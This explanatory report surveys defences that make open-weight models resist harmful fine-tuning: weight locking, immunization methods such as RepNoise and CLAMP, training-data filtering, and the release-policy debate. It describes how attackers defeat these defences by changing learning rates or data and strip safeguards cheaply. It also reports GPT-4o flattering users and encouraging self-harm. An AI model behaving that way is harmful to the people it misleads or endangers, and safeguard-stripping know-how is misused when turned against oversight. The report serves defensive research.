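Researchers at Apple have tried to make each training step require more computing resources instead of increasing the number of steps. In *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) replace certain blocks of a model with long chains of thin layers that compute nearly the same thing. A model in use can discard each layer's result as soon as the next layer has used it. Training has to keep those results in memory to work out how to adjust the weights, so training a longer chain takes more memory.

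Sakamoto and colleagues criticise earlier locks, including those by Rosati's group. They argue that an informed attacker can reverse simple rescalings of the weights with negligible effort, and that using training to find weights that resist training works against itself. Their own lock survived attacks they devised with full knowledge of how it works, but RepNoise and TAR also did well in their developers' own tests. Like SpecDef, the lock makes harmless fine-tuning harder too. It also assumes that the attacker cannot afford to train a copy of the model from its outputs. Sakamoto and colleagues acknowledge that one person could unlock the model and distribute it to everyone else.

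### The November 2026 study

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, asked whether immunization stops harmful training in general or only the attack its developers had in mind. The researchers, all at Virginia Tech, tested IMMA, MIMA, CLAMP and CondNum, four immunization methods. One of the researchers, Chris Thomas, also co-wrote the CLAMP paper. The team began with the attack from each method's original evaluation, then changed the harmful data, the training settings or the starting weights, one at a time.

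Most of the experiments used image models. In one set, the defender tried to stop an image generator from learning to imitate a particular artist. The score is the percentage by which immunization reduces the attacker's success compared with an unprotected model. Across five artists, IMMA averaged about 20 against the original attack and CLAMP about 30. When the attacker changed only the learning rate, the averages fell to about 3 and 9. MIMA, which protects several artists at once, fell from 21 to −5, so the immunized model learned the forbidden styles better than the unprotected one.

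Some protection survived. On one collection of car photographs, CondNum still scored 27 after the attacker altered the training images, down from 36. But even when defenders immunized a model using the attacker's own learning rate, protection stayed below its original level for both methods and all five artists.

The language-model results cover only CLAMP, on three models with roughly 1.5 to 2 billion parameters. The immunized models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5 per cent of requests after the original attack, but 60 to 82 per cent after an attack with altered training data. The first figure makes CLAMP look more effective than it is, because the original attack was weak. The reported scores imply that one of the models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, gave harmful answers only about 6 per cent of the time after this attack even without immunization.

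Li and colleagues tested none of Rudzicz's methods, and their explanation only partly applies to RepNoise. They attribute the failures to defences fitting too closely to one expected attack, which most of these methods simulate during immunization. RepNoise does not simulate an attack, but it depends on the harmful examples the defender chooses, and its developers had already found in 2024 that it could fail when the attacker changed the dataset or the learning rate. The new study makes it less likely that those failures were unique to RepNoise.

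### Filtering the training data

The strongest results so far come from keeping dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the data for a model's first and largest round of training. According to the survey by Casper and colleagues, models built this way can resist thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, and the filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed to train the model. Five of the ten people who wrote *Deep Ignorance* also signed the survey, so they were partly judging their own work.

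Rosati and colleagues found a smaller advantage. In their biology test, the filtered model took about 126 steps to reach 60 per cent correct answers at the highest learning rate, compared with 66 for TAR and 33 for RepNoise. At the next lower rate, it had not reached that mark after 510 steps, whereas RepNoise had passed it after 30. The filtered model also started closer to the mark than the others, with 41 per cent of answers correct. The attacker trained on questions from the same collection as the test, which may have taught the model both the biology and how to handle such questions.

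O'Brien and colleagues' filter also threw out many harmless documents. Even when filtering leaves a model with no knowledge of biological threats, the model can still answer questions about them if the user supplies a textbook or scientific paper. The survey identifies no safeguard against this that also survives tampering. One version of filtering was ineffective in a test of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model.

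More importantly for Rudzicz's work, filtering deals with a different part of the problem. Casper and colleagues report that it works best for whole scientific or technical fields and does not make lasting changes to simpler tendencies, such as producing toxic text or complying with harmful requests. Those are the behaviours RepNoise was meant to suppress. Developers also have to filter before the most expensive stage of training, so filtering cannot help with a model that already exists. The survey suggests combining the two approaches by running tamper-resistance methods during that stage or by studying filtered models to design better ones. It lists RepNoise among the methods whose training objectives could be more principled.

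### Continuing work

Rudzicz is still working on immunization. His website lists a 2026 Amazon award subtitled "Scalable Noising & Weight-Locking". The project covers both noising, the approach behind RepNoise, and weight locking, which includes SpecDef. "Scalable" suggests larger models than those in the RepNoise and SpecDef experiments, which had at most 20 billion parameters. Each training step on a larger model would take an attacker more compute.

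## Does Rudzicz favour technical defences over limits on release?

Rudzicz only partly favours technical defences over limits on release. He and his co-authors have put most of their effort into technical defences, and they want people to still be able to fine-tune open models. But none of their main papers on open weights argues against limiting release, and the 2026 survey that Rudzicz signed supports widening access in stages. Judging from these co-authored texts, he appears to see defences as a way to make open release safer, which is compatible with holding some models back.

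### The immunization papers

In *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, Rudzicz and his co-authors call for investment in defences so that developers can release models safely. They describe licences as "easily ignored" and say that immunized models "could provide much safer open weight release scenarios". They also want harmless fine-tuning to remain possible because of its "high social utility" for business and research. They assume that developers will keep publishing weights and look for ways to make this less dangerous.

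However, they leave it to compute governance, which is largely a job for regulators, to deal with attackers who can afford to train their own models. Their call for "defense-in-depth", or several layers of protection, is weaker evidence of support for regulation, because the other safeguards they mention, such as protection against jailbreaks, are also technical.

Researchers need harmful training examples to test a defence, but attackers could use the same examples. The group therefore suggests keeping such datasets private or releasing them under strong licences, though the second option is odd given its view that users ignore licences on models. The group evidently has no objection in principle to withholding something dangerous.

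Some of the defences they recommend would limit access. For strong resistance, they point to cryptographic methods that prevent anyone from modifying the weights without authorization. Somebody would then have to decide who may fine-tune the model, which is much closer to controlled access than to open release.

The February 2026 paper comes closest to explicitly comparing technical defences with limits on release. Rosati and colleagues write that the governance of open weights typically relies on "pro-open" measures, such as better licensing, or "pro-closed" ones, such as throttled releases. They present resistance to training as an emerging alternative to both, but accept that methods like theirs would not stop a state from developing weapons. They do not say whether a developer should publish a model that could help a state do so.

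Rudzicz may have said more in his two CBC interviews in September 2026. They took place just after warnings about AI had "triggered a heated global debate" (Karadeglija, 2026, *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world*), so they may have dealt with AI safety, though not necessarily with open weights.

### The 2026 survey

The survey by Casper and colleagues has authors from different sides of the debate, including Elizabeth Seger, who had argued for withholding some models, and Rishi Bommasani, who had argued that the evidence of added risk was thin. Others work at Hugging Face and the UK's AI Security Institute. Since all of them could sign the text, we can infer little from it about what any one of them would have written alone, but it shows what Rudzicz was willing to put his name to.

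The survey sets out 16 unsolved problems in five groups. Immunization belongs to the second.

| Group | Problems | What researchers still need to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 3 | Which harms filtering prevents; how to filter across languages and model sizes; whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data |
| Tamper-resistant training and unlearning | 3 | How to remove knowledge durably; how to plant false beliefs about dangerous procedures without side effects; how to stop a model from using harmful information it looks up |
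| Tampering tests | 4 | How to standardize tests; which modifications reveal the worst case; which attack settings are redundant; how to test thousands of models |
| Staged deployment | 3 | How easily attackers can reconstruct withheld parts of a model; how to make divided models fast enough; whether hardware locks and encryption are practical |
| Tracing models | 3 | How to make watermarks survive modification; how to identify a model's ancestors; how to prove what training a model has had |

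Casper and colleagues see benefits in open weights, which spread power more widely and allow more people to do research. For example, the release of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, let independent safety researchers study a system close to the frontier.

They also stress that release is irreversible. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version, but it could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

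Staged deployment partly addresses this problem. A developer first gives a small group of testers access, or lets people use the model without releasing all of it. The developer can then watch for unexpected uses and change the safeguards or the release plan before publishing the weights. In a split deployment, some of the model's layers run on the user's machine and the rest on the developer's server. This is slow because the two machines must communicate repeatedly while the model generates text. In experiments on small models, attackers have also easily reconstructed small hidden portions.

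Another possible stage is to sell fine-tuning through an interface. Casper and colleagues note that a developer using this as a trial would usually not want to block harmful training data, because the trial is meant to show how people would misuse the model once they had the weights. An immunized model could go through the same trial, so that real attackers would test the defence while the developer could still withdraw the model. The survey does not make this connection, but a technical defence and a limit on release could support each other in this way.

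The survey also lists hardware locks and encryption under staged deployment. A hardware lock ties a model to particular secure machines, while homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. Neither is close to practical use for large models. Existing encryption methods can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, but the Llama 2 model in the main RepNoise experiment has seven billion. Casper and colleagues say that models released in these ways are not open-weight in the usual sense, because users cannot run them independently. Rosati and colleagues recommend related techniques as a possible route to security guarantees, so the stronger defence they seek may make release less open.

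Casper and colleagues also knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. They checked the documentation of ten widely downloaded language models released between January and October 2025, each from a different organisation. The documentation for six mentioned safety measures in the choice of training data, but none mentioned tamper-resistant training or staged deployment. Developers may have done more than they reported, and later releases may differ. Still, few developers appear to have adopted the principle behind the Vulnerability Argument, that developers should test what other people could turn a model into.

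The survey leaves out non-technical measures, including governance, usage policies and identity checks on customers, but Casper and colleagues say the omission does not make them less crucial. They also write that some models, "even with safeguards", might enable acute misuse if developers published the weights, while keeping others closed might hinder science or concentrate power. This passage is hard to reconcile with a general preference for technical defences over limits on release.

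### Withholding the most capable models

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that some future models will be too dangerous to publish, "at least initially". They mean models that match or outperform people at a broad range of mental tasks and could help someone build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. They thought that models at the time had arguably not reached that point.

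Seger and colleagues argue that publishing ordinary software usually helps defenders more than attackers, because many people can find and fix its flaws. Flaws in a model are harder to find and repair, and its developer cannot make people install the corrected version. Attackers can also remove the model's safeguards and train it to do new things. Seger and colleagues want developers to assess what fine-tuning could add to a model before deciding whether to release it, and to consider staged release or special access for researchers and auditors. Where the stakes are high enough, they want governments to enforce safety measures through liability, licensing or fines.

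They expect that some withheld models may become safe to publish as society becomes more resilient and safety mechanisms improve. A working immunization method would be one such mechanism, so they disagree with Rudzicz's group less than it might seem. Outside tests have so far found existing methods easy to defeat, so the practical question is what to do until one works.

Seger was more relaxed about release in *Elizabeth Seger on Open Source AI*, a Hear This Idea podcast interview after the UK election of July 2024. She thought publishing a model would be a net benefit in the vast majority of cases. She also thought people overstate how irreversible it is, because if the main hosting sites remove a model, most people who want to harass somebody with it will not find a copy. A determined attacker still will, so she remained concerned about rare, extreme harms. Current immunization methods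 are similarly limited, since they are most likely to stop people with little skill or motivation.

Lawrence Lessig, the Harvard law professor who founded Creative Commons, uses stronger language, comparing an open-weight model to "a bomb that you're making available for free" in Transformer's *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights*. He rejects the argument that openness makes AI safer, as it does software, because nobody proposed to prevent nuclear war by giving every country the bomb. But he thinks open models are the only way AI will reach much of the developing world. He says he might not worry if chips had kill switches for dangerous models and nobody could strip out a model's safeguards. Rudzicz and his co-authors are trying to make safeguards that can't be removed.

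*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that withholding weights does not fix the underlying weakness, since closed models with fine-tuning access share it. But *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that once the weights are public, removing safeguards takes far fewer resources and cannot be undone.

### Asking for proof of added risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, ask how much harm open models add to what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. They propose six steps for finding out:

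1. Identify the threat, the attacker and the attacker's resources.
2. Establish how much risk exists without open models.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. On their own, those six could not show an increase in risk, though they were not necessarily wrong.

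The results differed greatly between harms. Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the models too. They judged the added risk to be higher for sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but someone can fine-tune an open image model on pictures of one person and share it with others who have no technical skill. Bommasani later told Tech Brew, in *Are open-source AI models worth the risk?*, that the evidence was comprehensive for these images and for child abuse material. He said it was less clear for scams using cloned voices, and he had not seen it grow materially stronger for biological weapons.

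Rudzicz and his co-authors have worked on immunization mainly for text models, although the evidence of added harm was strongest for image models. In the February 2026 paper, Rosati and colleagues did test defences on Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. They took a version that no longer produced much nudity and retrained it to do so. Nudity then appeared in about 119 of 205 images without a defence, about 62 with IMMA and none with SpecDef. But an attacker who knows about SpecDef can undo it, and Kapoor and colleagues point out that people will go on misusing models already in circulation, however well developers protect new ones.

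Kapoor and colleagues also say that their framework can't determine whether a model should be released. It doesn't weigh risks against benefits, and it covers only harms that somebody has already thought of. Waiting for evidence is also riskier when a released model can't be withdrawn if it turns out to be dangerous.

Their finding on software flaws now needs revisiting. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not greatly favour attackers. In September 2026, an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools by itself. Its ability was comparable to that of Mythos Preview, a model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. This account comes from a report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee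 on the Chinese Communist Party. The committees add that anyone could strip the Zhipu model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars in computing costs. Defenders may still have had better tools, but their lead was short.

### Developers who do not immunize

A third group accepts open release but wants developers to build protection into the model. This position is the closest to that of the immunization papers. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) treats such protection as part of a developer's responsibility when publishing weights. But even if the methods improve, immunization protects only the models whose developers choose to use it. *Beyond the Binary* warns that such safeguards "may remain underutilised" without better incentives and clearer norms.

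Immunizing one model achieves little if an unprotected rival can do the same work, because an attacker who wants help with hacking can choose the least protected model that is good enough. Casper and colleagues found, for example, that the documentation for Zhipu's GLM-4.5 model mentioned none of the five kinds of safeguard in their survey.

Developers also have commercial reasons not to immunize. The House report lists customization, price and performance among the reasons American companies are adopting Chinese models. The companies it examined used them for customer assistance, coding and inventory, as Smalley reported in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026). A defence like SpecDef, which blocks all fine-tuning, would make a model less attractive to such customers. The definition of immunization makes trainability optional, but developers may not adopt a defence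 voluntarily unless it keeps the model trainable. Casper and colleagues accept that private companies currently have limited incentives to develop strong safeguards, but suggest that effective ones could help developers avoid a backlash against open models.

Governments could make some protection compulsory. Kapoor and colleagues object to rules that hold open developers responsible for what other people do with a model, since developers cannot monitor this. Requiring developers to test a model against harmful fine-tuning before release would largely avoid the objection, because they control the test. Requiring them to immunize the model would be harder to justify while no method withstands a competent attacker, and it might encourage them to add a superficial defence and call the model safe.

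Existing policy on open release is mixed. The EU's AI Act partly exempts open models from its obligations, as Kapoor and colleagues noted in February 2024. Article 53 of the Act, as adopted later that year, denies this exemption to general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk. The EU therefore treats open models differently depending on how dangerous they are, much as Seger and colleagues recommend. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, a 2024 US government report found that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended building the capacity to monitor them and act if necessary. The House report of November 2026 expresses much more alarm about Chinese models, but its first set of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative", and it criticises the United States for having no competitive open-weight model. No official Canadian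 position on releasing weights has been found.

When withholding weights is voluntary, it has the same weakness as immunization. If one company keeps a model closed, attackers can wait for another to publish something similar. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by 6 to 12 months. Either measure can give defenders time to prepare, but only until someone releases an equally capable open model without immunizing it.
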